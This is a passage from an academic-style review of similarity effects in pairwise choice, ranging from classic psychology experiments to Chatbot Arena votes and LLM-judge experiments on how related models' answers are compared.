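Mellers and Biagini's explanation differs from a decisiveness multiplier because extra weight on one attribute can make people prefer the worse option. A multiplier only enlarges the existing quality gap, so it can never do this. In a 1969 experiment, Tversky used five gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each step along the series added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, and the average payout rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Between any two neighbouring gambles, some participants tended to choose the one with the larger prize, even though its average payout was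 lower, apparently ignoring the small difference in chances. But the same participants chose the last gamble over the first.

Cycles like this break even weak transitivity. Tversky had selected these participants because they had already behaved inconsistently. Rieskamp and colleagues conclude that such cycles occur reliably under some conditions but are rare overall.

### The celebrity experiment

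Strong transitivity fails much more often. Rieskamp and colleagues report failures in 25% of triples in a 1961 experiment with monetary gambles, and in 26% in a 1962 experiment with cigarettes as prizes. The highest rate, 46%, comes from a 1971 experiment by Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno. By comparison, strong transitivity would fail two thirds of the time if three win rates satisfied weak transitivity but were otherwise in random order. Some failures will occur by chance when the true win rates are close together, so these percentages alone don't show how badly a single-score model fits.

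Rumelhart and Greeno's data allow a better test. *Elimination-by-Aspects Models* (Wickelmaier, 2025) describes their experiment, in which 234 participants saw pairs of names from a list of nine celebrities and chose the person they would rather talk to for an hour. The list contained three politicians (Lyndon Johnson, Harold Wilson and Charles de Gaulle), three athletes (Johnny Unitas, Carl Yastrzemski and A. J. Foyt) and three actresses (Brigitte Bardot, Elizabeth Taylor and Sophia Loren). There is no independent measure of how good each conversation would have been, so the quality gaps have to be estimated from the votes.

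Each student judged all 36 pairs of nine celebrities. The Bradley-Terry model fits the results with eight free scores, which leaves 28 degrees of freedom. If the model were right, its deviance, a measure of misfit, would be around 28. The documentation page *OptiPt* (Wickelmaier, 2021) gives a deviance of 78.2. Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model adds one value for each group of celebrities to represent the features its members share. This reduces the deviance to 30.2 on 25 degrees of freedom, about what would be expected if this model were right. The test treats votes by the same student as independent, so its exact significance level is uncertain.

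In the better-fitting model, a celebrity's total value includes the value shared with the group, which cancels out in choices within that group. The estimates in *OptiPt* imply these win rates:

| Pair | From total values | With the shared value cancelled | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson over Wilson | 61% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Loren over Bardot | 68% | 80% | 1.8 |
| Unitas over Yastrzemski | 57% | 71% | 3.1 |

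In the actual votes, 159 of the 234 participants (68%) chose Johnson over Wilson. The multiplier is largest for the athletes because the group value makes up most of each athlete's total. A single k for "similar" pairs would therefore be a rough average even within one experiment.

Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, fitted a model to these data without specifying which celebrities belonged together. The model places the celebrities on a two-dimensional map and assumes that each choice goes to whoever is nearer to an ideal point, which moves from one choice to the next. The politicians, athletes and actresses formed separate clusters on the map, so the choices alone contained information about similarity. When they fitted a tree instead of a map, Bardot ended up closer to the athletes than to the other actresses, which suggests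 that groups that seem obvious to a researcher may not match the similarities that affect people's choices.

### Caution or a noisier comparison

Choices between dissimilar options may stay near 50% because people are cautious about options they find risky or hard to assess, or because the comparison is noisier. Caution should make people avoid such an option whatever the alternative is, while noise should keep choices close to 50% whether the option is better or worse than its alternative.

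Jerome Busemeyer ran an experiment in 1985 that helps to separate the two. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and he paid them according to the results. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the payoffs of the low-risk gamble had a standard deviation of 5 cents and those of the high-risk gamble had one of 50 cents. Rieskamp and colleagues report how often people took the gamble:

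| Gamble | Against a sure loss of 1 cent | Against a sure gain of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 75% | 30% |
| High-risk | 56% | 50% |

Improving the sure amount by two cents had a large effect on choices about the low-risk gamble and hardly any on choices about the high-risk one. On the log-odds scale, the effect was eight times as large for the low-risk gamble, close to the tenfold ratio that Thurstone's model would predict from the gambles' standard deviations. Caution would instead have made people choose the high-risk gamble less often at both sure amounts. Interpolation suggests that, halfway between the two sure amounts, people would choose either gamble 53% of the time, so there's no sign that they avoided the high-risk gamble because of its risk.

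Busemeyer varied how widely the payoffs ranged, not how similar the options looked, so his results show how noisy comparisons affect choices but don't prove that dissimilarity creates the noise. Shubatt and Yang provide more direct evidence from large sets of choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. Under their measure of tradeoffs, dissimilar options are harder to compare unless one dominates the other. The measure predicted response times, how unsure people felt about their choices, and how often they made mistakes.

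The mistakes also help rule out a different kind of caution, in which people wait for more evidence before deciding. In psychologists' models of such decisions, waiting makes choices slower but more accurate, so people who are slow, unsure and often wrong are more likely to be having trouble with the comparison.

People can answer more cautiously on a rating scale than in a forced choice. Someone who clearly prefers one gamble may still mark a point near the middle of the scale because the gambles are so different. This could explain part of the 51% result for gambles, which Rieskamp and colleagues converted from ratings. It explains the rectangle results less well, because the inmates had to choose one rectangle or the other.

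### One person's noise or many people's tastes

Pooled choices can also be close to even because people disagree. Carroll and De Soete point out that only pooled results exist for the celebrity experiment. Some students may simply have preferred politicians and others athletes, while largely agreeing about who was most interesting within each group. The same problem applies to the rectangle experiment. If some inmates saw tall rectangles as larger and others saw wide ones as larger, their pooled choices would be closer to even when the shapes differed, even if each inmate found every comparison easy.

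Si developed a statistical test for this explanation and applied it to the snack-food experiment and to one in which people judged the similarity of images. Differences between people were enough to explain the failures of transitivity in both, even though the image experiment asked for perceptual judgments, where differences in taste might seem less important. This explanation fitted more of the real data than varying difficulty did, and it ruled out more randomly generated data, so its better fit wasn't just a result of greater flexibility.

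Soltani and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because the experimenters tuned the lotteries separately for each student. If a student is indifferent between the safe lottery and the risky one, and their choices depend only on one value per lottery, they should choose the improved lottery equally often against both. The averages across students should then be equal too, but they were 95% and 78%. Errors in the tuning could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

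Several experimenters have measured people's consistency by repeating questions. If someone picks one option with probability p each time, the chance of giving two different answers is 2p(1 − p). A person with a fixed ranking never changes answers. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people typically reverse about 25% of their choices between gambles with similar average payouts but different risk, which corresponds to picking one gamble about 85% of the time. In a 2001 experiment by John Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. On average they changed 11% of their answers between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two. Hey didn't let them say they were indifferent, so some of these reversals may be between options they liked equally.

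Shubatt and Yang repeated questions to test whether tradeoffs make people less consistent. Participants were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the comparisons with the most severe tradeoffs than on those with the mildest. Fixed differences in taste cannot produce this result. People also waver between options they like equally, but Shubatt and Yang report that neither closeness in value nor differences between people fully account for the result. For the goods with several attributes, they set the value of each option themselves, so they could identify mistakes without inferring quality from the choices. Their model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between these goods and more than 90% for lotteries and delayed payments.

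Si's results and Shubatt and Yang's are compatible, because pooled votes can reflect both disagreement between people and comparisons that individuals find hard.

### Choices among three options

Experiments with larger menus test a different part of the theory, because adding an option can change the odds between the first two. In *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) designed an early test of Debreu's objection. They illustrated the objection with one cup of tea and two of coffee, but used wagers in the experiment. Because the experiment added a near-copy of one option as a third, it tested the axiom on larger menus rather than the product rule for pairs.

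A near-copy that is clearly worse can have the opposite effect. In Rieskamp and colleagues' example, a buyer can't decide between a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. The shop then adds a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display, which is worse than the 3-pound one but still lighter than the 6-pound one. Few people would buy the new laptop, but adding it makes the 3-pound one more popular. This is the decoy effect, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

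Adding a third option can also make an existing option more popular by placing it between two extremes. Itamar Simonson demonstrated this compromise effect in 1989 with three cameras, which ranged from cheap and basic to expensive and good. When people compared any two of the cameras, they were roughly indifferent between them. When all three were available, they chose the middle one more often than either of the others. Under Luce's axiom, they would have chosen each camera about a third of the time.

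Early explanations of the attraction and compromise effects relied on how consumers think about products, such as their dislike of losses. In *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), Trueblood and her co-authors found the similarity, attraction and compromise effects in a single perceptual task. They argue that their results challenge both those explanations and the choice rules that theories of perception usually assume.

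Rieskamp and colleagues use "attraction effect" only for decoys that are much worse than one option but not strictly dominated by it, such as a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13.2-inch display. They call the effect of strictly dominated decoys the "asymmetric dominance effect", but other writers use "attraction effect" for both.

Whether an experiment finds an attraction effect also depends on the comparison it uses. The stricter test is whether adding a decoy raises an option's share above its share in the original pair. This would violate regularity, the principle that adding an option never increases another option's share. A weaker test compares two menus of three, one with a decoy for each option. Suppose X and Y each get 50% of choices as a pair. With a decoy for X, the shares are 48% for X, 42% for Y and 10% for the decoy, and with a decoy for Y, the shares of X and Y are reversed. X does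 better with its own decoy than with Y's, which counts as an attraction effect under the weaker test. Regularity still holds, because neither share exceeds the original 50%. A positive result on either test would contradict the nested logit if the decoy shares a nest with X.

In 2006 Rieskamp and colleagues described violations of regularity as highly robust. Experimenters had found them for gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates, both when the same people saw several menus and when different groups each saw one. The violations became stronger when people deliberated longer, so haste is an unlikely cause.

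Later results are less uniform. In *Categorization with multiple items*, participants chose which of two or three items was most likely to belong to a category they had learned. When the items varied on one dimension, a decoy made people less likely to choose the item that dominated it (a repulsion effect). When they varied on two, there was a small attraction effect, but it may have come from where the items appeared on the screen. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, decoys work when some comparisons are harder than others. Comparisons on a single dimension may all be easy, so the decoy would give neither item an advantage. This could explain the lack of attraction, but not the repulsion.

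### From simple stimuli to long answers

The experiments support a similarity effect in pairs, but their multipliers are poor guides to its size for AI answers. Experimenters often choose options that are easy to compare. With rectangles, for example, people can see height and width at once, and area determines which is larger. A long answer can be better or worse in accuracy, completeness, reasoning, tone and layout, and there is no agreed formula for combining these, so researchers usually have to estimate the quality gap from votes.

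More attributes could strengthen the effect. Suppose two answers differ on n attributes of equal importance, and each difference is equally likely to favour either answer. The advantages and disadvantages then mostly offset each other, and Shubatt and Yang's ratio is typically about 1/√n. The ratio is about 0.2 for two unrelated answers that differ on 25 attributes and about 0.5 for two near-copies that differ on four, so the better near-copy should be easier to identify.

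This calculation assumes that the judge notices all the differences. In the laboratory, similar options usually differ in a way that people can see immediately, such as a higher prize. But Tversky's participants overlooked small differences in the chance of winning even though each gamble had only two numbers. A judge who overlooks an error in a long answer may decide on style instead, which could produce a lopsided verdict for the worse answer.

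The celebrity experiment most closely resembles a comparison of AI models because its options fall into natural families. But its participants saw the names, so a student could prefer politicians as a group without considering what any particular politician might say. Votes on Chatbot Arena are blind, so family resemblance can affect them only if it shows in the text.

*Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) reviews evidence that people's judgments of similarity have much in common with their decisions. If people rate two answers as similar partly because they find them easy to compare, those ratings can't independently explain why the comparison was easy. Measures based on the text itself avoid this circularity, but they may miss the similarities that matter to a judge.

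## Human votes on chatbot answers

Researchers can use Chatbot Arena to test the same predictions on long answers, with far more choices than in any of the laboratory experiments. But they can measure the quality gap between two chatbots only through votes. Bakshi and colleagues therefore compare each pair's direct results with the two models' results against other opponents. They find that votes between related models are more lopsided than those other results imply.

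### Multipliers for related models

Their main data set is a public log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by lineage, relying on the models' public names and their developers' descriptions:

- Version pairs are one model at different dates or in different modes, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4.
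- Size pairs belong to one generation but differ in size or tier, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.
- Same-lab pairs come from one developer but from different generations.
- All other pairs count as unrelated.

Sorting the pairs first makes the test stricter, because an analyst who could pick a separate multiplier for each pair after seeing the votes could fit almost any set of win rates. With the labels fixed, the analyst estimates only three multipliers, and unrelated pairs serve as the reference with k = 1.

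The table gives the multipliers with ties dropped, for pairs with at least 50 decided votes. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 | k, 2025 | k, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.35 (1.12–1.62) |
| Size | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.25 (1.17–1.34) |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) | 1.12 (1.07–1.17) |

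In the larger data set, the multiplier is higher for more closely related models. The nested logit requires this order, and correlated noise predicts it if such models share more quirks.

The first column of estimates is based on more than a million decided votes, but the small number of model families limits their precision. The 17 version pairs come from only 12 families, and three of the pairs are versions of GPT-3.5. Bakshi and colleagues therefore calculated the 2023–24 intervals by resampling whole families. Leaving out any one family moves the version multiplier only between 1.34 and 1.43, so no single family produces the result. However, four of the 12 families, containing nine of the 17 pairs, come from OpenAI.

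Based on results against shared opponents, the larger of the two Llama 3 models should win 60.3% of decided votes against the smaller, but it won 64.7%. In log-odds, this is a rise from 0.42 to 0.61, a multiplier of about 1.45. The average multiplier for size pairs, 1.26, would raise 60.3% to only 62.9%. Other pairs differ more from the win rates their scores predict. Plain scores predict that the preview version of 01.AI's Yi-Large would win 55% of decided votes against the regular version, but it won 65% of 229.

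### The check through shared opponents

A drawback of the multipliers in the table is that the fit estimates them together with the scores, so votes between related models also influence the scores used as the baseline. Bakshi and colleagues ran a second check that keeps the two separate.

For example, the two Llamas can be compared indirectly through any third model that both have faced. Under the product rule, the larger Llama's log-odds against that model minus the smaller one's equals the log-odds of the larger Llama over the smaller one. Averaging this difference over all shared opponents, with more weight on the better-measured ones, gives an estimate that uses none of the votes between the two Llamas.

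They did this for every pair with at least three shared opponents and plotted the direct log-odds against the indirect ones. If Bradley-Terry holds, the points should lie around a line with slope 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.10 for same-lab pairs, 1.23 for size pairs and 1.28 for version pairs.

Related models also tend to be close in strength, and even among unrelated pairs, the fifth with the smallest gaps in strength had a slope of 1.08. To rule out closeness in strength as the cause, the researchers compared related pairs with unrelated pairs that had the same spread of gaps. The slope for version pairs was still 0.28 higher, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.53.

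### The 2025 replication

A newer release covers 53 models and 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. All three multipliers are again above 1, and together they differ from Bradley-Terry by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). Each estimate is imprecise because the release has only a thirteenth as many votes as the first data set. The interval for the version multiplier runs from 0.97 to 2.37, which is consistent with anything from no effect to one far larger than in the first data set.

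The replication is stronger evidence for the effect than for the order of the relations. When Bakshi and colleagues also include pairs with 30 to 49 decided votes, the same-lab multiplier (1.17) is slightly higher than the one for sizes (1.15).

### More ties and more lopsided wins

Voters declare a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Closeness in strength does not explain the difference, since size pairs tie more often than unrelated pairs at all four levels of closeness, and version pairs do at three of them.

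These rates appear to include votes for "both are bad". In the same log, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts 18.7% plain ties and 17.0% "both are bad", about 36% in total. Near-copies that give the same answer can receive either verdict, depending on whether the answer is right or wrong.

Evidence on when people vote for a tie fits this explanation. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score the prompts from 3,000 Arena votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two models often arrive at the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference. Tang and colleagues scored the prompts rather than the similarity of the answers, so this evidence is indirect.

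Near-copies tie more often and also produce more lopsided wins. Thurstone's model predicts both effects when the noise is correlated.

A simpler explanation is that voters call ties more readily between related models, which would remove the closest contests and make the remaining votes look more lopsided. The Rao-Kupper tie model, in which a judge declares a tie when the two impressions differ by less than a threshold, gives a rough estimate of this effect. For two nearly equal systems, the log-odds among decided votes equal the underlying gap multiplied by one plus the tie rate. Raising the tie rate from 35% to 44% would therefore increase decisiveness by a factor of 1.44/1.35, or about 1.07, well short of 1.37.

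The size of the effect still depends on the tie rule, especially for versions:

| Treatment of ties | Version | Size | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Plain ties kept, with Davidson's model | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| All ties kept, with Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| All ties count as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The last row is low because related models tie more often, and counting ties as half wins pulls a win rate towards 50%. Near 50%, this scales the log-odds by the share of decided votes, which is 56% for versions and 65% for unrelated pairs. Multiplying 1.37 by 56/65 gives 1.18, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for sizes gives 1.10. Counting ties as half wins on a leaderboard therefore masks about half of the effect but doesn't remove its cause.

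The third row probably reflects the "both are bad" votes. Davidson's model assumes that ties become rarer as the quality gap widens, so it counts these votes as evidence of a small gap. But two weak AI models can both fail on a hard prompt even if one is much better than the other.

### Timing

Arena shows a new model especially often just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry scores assume pairings are chosen without bias. If two versions met mostly in one month and faced their other opponents in another, changes in the voters or prompts could make their head-to-head results look inconsistent with their results against other models.

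Voters changed over this period. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* finds that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for pairs of models that stayed the same. But the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend in 2024. Rising standards are therefore a bigger problem for comparing tie rates than for multipliers based on decided votes.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the timing explanation in several ways. They scored every model separately for each week, so that each direct result was compared only with results from the same week. The multipliers hardly changed, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. If launch-period sampling had inflated the version multiplier, dropping each model's first four weeks should have lowered it, but it rose to 1.64. If joint launches caused the effect, unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other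 should also have shown it, but the multiplier for 387 such pairs was 0.99.

### Prompts and topics

Related models might also be compared on unusual prompts. Bakshi and colleagues reweighted each pair's votes to match the difficulty, language, coding content and conversation length of the prompts that unrelated pairs received. The multipliers stayed at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13. They also stayed above 1 when the researchers used only English prompts, only coding prompts or only other prompts, and when they removed repeated prompts.

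The multiplier for sizes varied most across prompts, from 1.09 on the hardest to 1.51 on the easiest. The 1.26 figure is therefore a poor guide to how a large and a small model will compare on a specialised benchmark.

Two versions of a model may also be strong on the same kinds of prompts and weak on the same kinds. Even if voters followed Bradley-Terry on every prompt, pooling the prompts could then make votes between the two versions look unusually decisive, just as pooling people with different tastes can.

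To test this, the researchers sorted the prompts in the two releases that include text into 20 topics by vocabulary. Related models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same topics. For versions in the 2025 release, the correlation was 0.34 higher than for unrelated pairs. But giving each model a separate score for each topic did not lower the multipliers. The version multiplier rose from 1.24 to 1.46 in the 2025 release, and from 1.57 to 1.65 in a release from summer 2024.

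This makes broad differences between topics an unlikely cause, but narrower ones remain possible. One coding topic may include requests both to fix a single line and to write a whole program. Arena visitors judge each prompt only once, so an analyst cannot estimate a win rate for each prompt.

### Which similarities matter

Family labels are a stand-in for similarity. The two releases with answer text allow a direct measurement, and Bakshi and colleagues compared three kinds:

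- Wording similarity is high when two answers use the same words, with more weight on rare words.
- Formatting similarity compares the number of headings, list items, bold phrases, code blocks, paragraphs and emoji, as well as length.
- Similarity of meaning compares numerical representations of the answers from a language model, usually based on the first 128 tokens (pieces of words).

They averaged each measure over all of a pair's votes and let k depend on that average instead of the family labels. The table shows how much each measure improved the fit over plain Bradley-Terry. Chance would give an improvement of about 1 for a single measure and about 3 for the labels. The other columns give the factor by which k rises with each standard deviation of similarity.

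| Predictor of decisiveness | Improvement, 2024 | Factor, 2024 | Improvement, 2025 | Factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family labels | 15.5 | – | 13.3 | – |
| Wording | 9.6 | 1.08 | 66.9 | 1.12 |
| Formatting | 14.1 | 1.07 | 38.1 | 1.09 |
| Meaning | 2.2 | 1.03 | 26.8 | 1.07 |

In both releases, wording and formatting predict decisiveness better than meaning does. Measuring the meaning of whole answers instead of their openings didn't help, possibly because any two reasonable answers to a prompt are about the same thing. In the 2024 release, most of the formatting effect came from lists. Large differences in length had the opposite effect. In the 2025 release, each standard deviation of difference in length multiplied k by 0.92.

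Formatting could affect which answer people vote for. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decided votes on Compar:IA, a French government site. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after accounting for the models and the answers' length and language. This influence largely cancels when two models format their answers alike, but when their formatting differs, the advantage can shift from prompt to prompt and make the overall result less predictable.

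### Why the two releases disagree

The evidence on whether surface similarity explains the whole family effect differs between releases. Adding family labels to wording improved the fit by 0.8 in 2025, no more than expected by chance, and by 7.9 in 2024.

Versions are 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike in wording than the average pair. In 2025, when the factor was 1.12 per standard deviation, wording alone would give versions a k of roughly 1.3 to 1.4, which is more than the estimated 1.24. In 2024, when the factor was 1.08, it would give only about 1.2 to 1.3, which is less than the estimated 1.57.

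The smaller number of votes in the 2024 sample does not explain the difference between the 2024 and 2025 results. Bakshi and colleagues drew 50 random samples from the 2025 votes, each the size of the 2024 sample, and recalculated similarity in each. The labels typically improved the fit by 1.2 and never by more than 7.9. The difference must therefore come from the models, the voters or the prompts, but the data don't show which. Related models in 2024 may have shared habits that these measures don't capture, such as making the same factual errors, but nobody has tested this.

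Even the 2025 result doesn't prove that similar wording causes decisive votes. Developers build two versions of a model from much the same data and methods, so their answers are alike in many ways besides wording. A proper test would rewrite one answer to be more or less like the other without changing its quality, then collect new votes.

### Ratings and randomised pairings

Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed three other sets of human judgments. The first was PRISM, in which 1,396 people typed prompts and rated up to four answers on one screen, using a slider from 1 to 100. The models dated from late 2023.

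Ratings show correlated noise more directly than votes do. When the same person rated answers from two models, each rating's deviation from that model's average could be compared. For unrelated models, the correlation between the two deviations was 0.14, partly because some people rate everything generously. It was 0.50 for two versions of a model, 0.27 for two sizes of a model and 0.33 for two models from the same lab. In Thurstone's formula, these correlations imply multipliers of 1.31, 1.08 and 1.13, respectively. The multipliers for versions and same-lab models are close to the Arena estimates, but the multiplier for sizes is lower.

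However, PRISM contains only two version pairs, and the multipliers estimated from people's actual choices are too imprecise to confirm these figures. The correlations also can't separate noise from taste, since someone who likes Claude's tone will rate two versions of Claude highly.

PRISM showed people up to four answers at once, so its data can also be used to test Debreu's prediction. The odds that people chose a third model over one of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and 2.1 were 1.5 times as high when the other version was also on the screen. The odds did not clearly shift when the pair was two sizes of the same model or two models from the same lab.

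The second data set, MultiPref, avoids the problem that Arena chooses which models are compared. Its creators planned about 500 comparisons for each possible pairing of six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair of answers. The multiplier was 1.47 for the one size pair (interval 0.83 to 2.37) and 1.11 for two same-lab pairs (interval 0.93 to 1.31). Both estimates are in the same direction as Arena's, but the six models include too few related models for a precise estimate.

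### Preferences between summaries

For the third data set, released in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues paid trained labellers to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. It matters because reward modelling often compares two answers from the same model, the most similar kind of pair. The reference pair, for which k = 1, is a human-written summary and a model's.

Across 177,467 comparisons, two summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24). This resembles the Arena effect, but other results point against it. When estimated separately, the multiplier was 1.02 in the data used to train the project's reward models and 1.08 in the rest, and neither is clearly above 1. Among pairs of model-written summaries, decisiveness fell by about 7% for each standard deviation increase in similarity of meaning. Summaries from different sizes of one model family had a multiplier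 of 0.89.

Bakshi and colleagues call this test inconclusive, partly because some estimates changed when they used more simulated draws. A limited-attention model predicts the decline with similarity if differences between similar summaries are easy to miss. The labellers also felt less confident about two summaries from the same model than the quality gap would suggest. The Arena result may therefore not extend to reward models, especially for short texts that must all cover the same facts.

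### Cyclic patterns in Arena votes

Xing tested the one-score rule on an earlier Arena release without considering which models were related. The test adds up log-odds around a loop of models, which always gives zero under Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example with win rates of 60%, 70% and 72%, the sum from A to B, B to C and back to A is 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.94 ≈ 0.31. Xing calls the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce "cyclic", but it can arise even when, as here, A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C.

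Among 15,001 decided votes on 32 models, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in log-odds. Random variation in the votes would produce 2.5% on average and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06.

The finding is separate evidence that one score per model does not describe Arena votes exactly, though the departure is small. It doesn't identify the cause. Limited attention, correlated noise, differing tastes or a changing mix of prompts could each produce a cyclic part, and Xing notes that pooling votes over people and prompts may be enough. Unlike this test, the family labels show where votes depart from the scores and in which direction. On Arena, votes between near-copies are more decisive than the scores imply, which counts against the simple form of the attention account, in which voters overlook the small differences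 between near-copies.

### Noise, tastes or prompt mix

Arena's votes cannot show whether similarity makes each comparison easier or whether the effect comes from pooling votes from different people. The log identifies voters by network address and has fewer than four votes per address on average, too few to learn most voters' tastes, let alone how consistently they would judge the same pair again.

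There is good evidence that users' tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fits a choice model to 115,396 votes from the same two releases. It estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, although the average user mildly likes both. Two versions of a model probably use emoji and tables about equally often, so these tastes would largely cancel out when users compare the two.

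Their estimates also give a rough idea of how much of the effect taste could explain. If users' tastes for the difference between two answers have a standard deviation of σ on the log-odds scale, pooling their votes divides the log-odds by about √(1 + 0.35σ²). For taste alone to produce the version multiplier of 1.37, σ would have to be about 1.6 for unrelated pairs and zero for pairs of versions. The estimated standard deviation is 1.0 for the presence of emoji, 0.8 for a table and 0.3 for one standard deviation of length. Only 11% of answers contain emoji and 6% contain a table, so most pairs don't differ on either. Tastes for these features could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

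Even this estimate doesn't isolate differences between people. Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote as independent and acknowledge that some of the spread may come from one person wanting different things on different occasions. For example, someone may want a table when comparing laptops but not when asking for advice. This variation would be classed as taste in their model, as noise in Thurstone's, and as an effect of the mix of prompts in an analysis by topic.

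The evidence fits a mixture of causes. The mix of prompts is unlikely to be the only cause, because the multipliers remain when each topic is scored separately. Differences in taste almost certainly contribute. Correlated noise within individual votes is a plausible cause but unproven.

### Decisive votes and accurate ones

A vote is more decisive when it follows the scores more closely, and the scores reflect whatever voters like. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. With style and model held fixed, an average user picks an answer graded 10 over one graded 7 only 57% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Together, these estimates imply that the answer graded 7 would win slightly more than half the time if it were one standard deviation longer. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16%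 of users give accuracy no weight, though the grading model's errors may account for some of this.

Experts don't provide a simple standard either. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects votes on chatbots that search the web, asked three experts to judge 100 of its comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to rank long research reports and found only 55% agreement among them. It concludes that overall preferences are suited to ranking whole systems, and that checking a particular quality, such as whether citations support the claims, requires asking about it directly.

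Similarity can therefore strengthen the effect of a bias as easily as that of a sound judgment. If a new version of a model differs from the old one mainly by writing longer answers, voters may favour it by a wide margin even if it is no more accurate. Visitors preferred the larger Llama's answers to the smaller one's 64.7% of the time, but the 4.4 points above the implied figure are not evidence that it was right more often.

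## Controlled experiments with language models as judges

Chatbot Arena's votes can't show whether adding a third answer would change the odds between the first two, or whether a voter would make the same choice again. Researchers can test both with language models as judges, because they can control which answers the judge sees and repeat a question. In the main experiment of this kind, near-copies took votes from each other, but the effect was small, and for two of the four judges it disappeared when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt.

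### A third answer on the menu

Bakshi and colleagues drew 200 English prompts at random from Arena and had eight inexpensive models answer them. The models were three Llamas from Meta (3.1 8B, 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B), two versions of Mistral Small, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They include two version pairs (the 70B Llamas and the Mistrals) and two size pairs (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the Qwens). Four judges from different labs read each prompt with two or three anonymous answers and replied with the letter of the best one, without reasoning first. They made 138,400 judgments in all.

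The test of Luce's axiom compares two menus of three answers. One contains an answer A, a near-copy A′ from a related model, and an outsider T. In the other, an unrelated answer U replaces A′. Under the axiom, the odds of T over A are the same on both menus. If near-copies take votes mainly from each other, A loses more votes to A′ than to U, so the odds of T over A are higher when A′ is present. The measure is the shift in log-odds:

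δ = log[P(T) / P(A)] with A′ on the menu − log[P(T) / P(A)] with U on the menu.

Each answer appeared once in each position, but this doesn't fully remove position bias. When a judge sometimes picks a position regardless of content, every answer's share moves towards a third, which shifts δ if U is stronger or weaker than A′. The researchers therefore chose a U of about the same strength as A′.

Averaged over the four judges, δ was +0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. The near-copy therefore raised the odds of T over A by about 11%, which would turn an even split of their votes into 52.5% for T. For three equally strong answers, the nested logit gives δ = (1 − λ) × log 2. Perfect duplicates, like Debreu's two Beethoven recordings, have λ = 0 and would produce a δ of 0.69. A δ of 0.10 corresponds to a λ of 0.86 and a decisiveness multiplier of 1.17.

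The result does not depend on how the researchers chose U. A randomly chosen U also gave a mean of +0.10. The researchers matched the strengths using scores from two of the judges, and the other two judges also gave a mean of +0.10.

### Pooled results and results within a prompt

These figures pool all 200 prompts, so they may partly reflect near-copies that do well and badly on the same prompts. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also calculated the shift in odds within each prompt and then averaged over prompts:

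| Judge | δ pooled over prompts | δ within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Mean | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The mean falls from +0.10 to +0.03, but the judges differ. For GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek, the effect is almost as large within prompts, so the mix of prompts can't explain it. For Gemini and Haiku, no clear effect remains.

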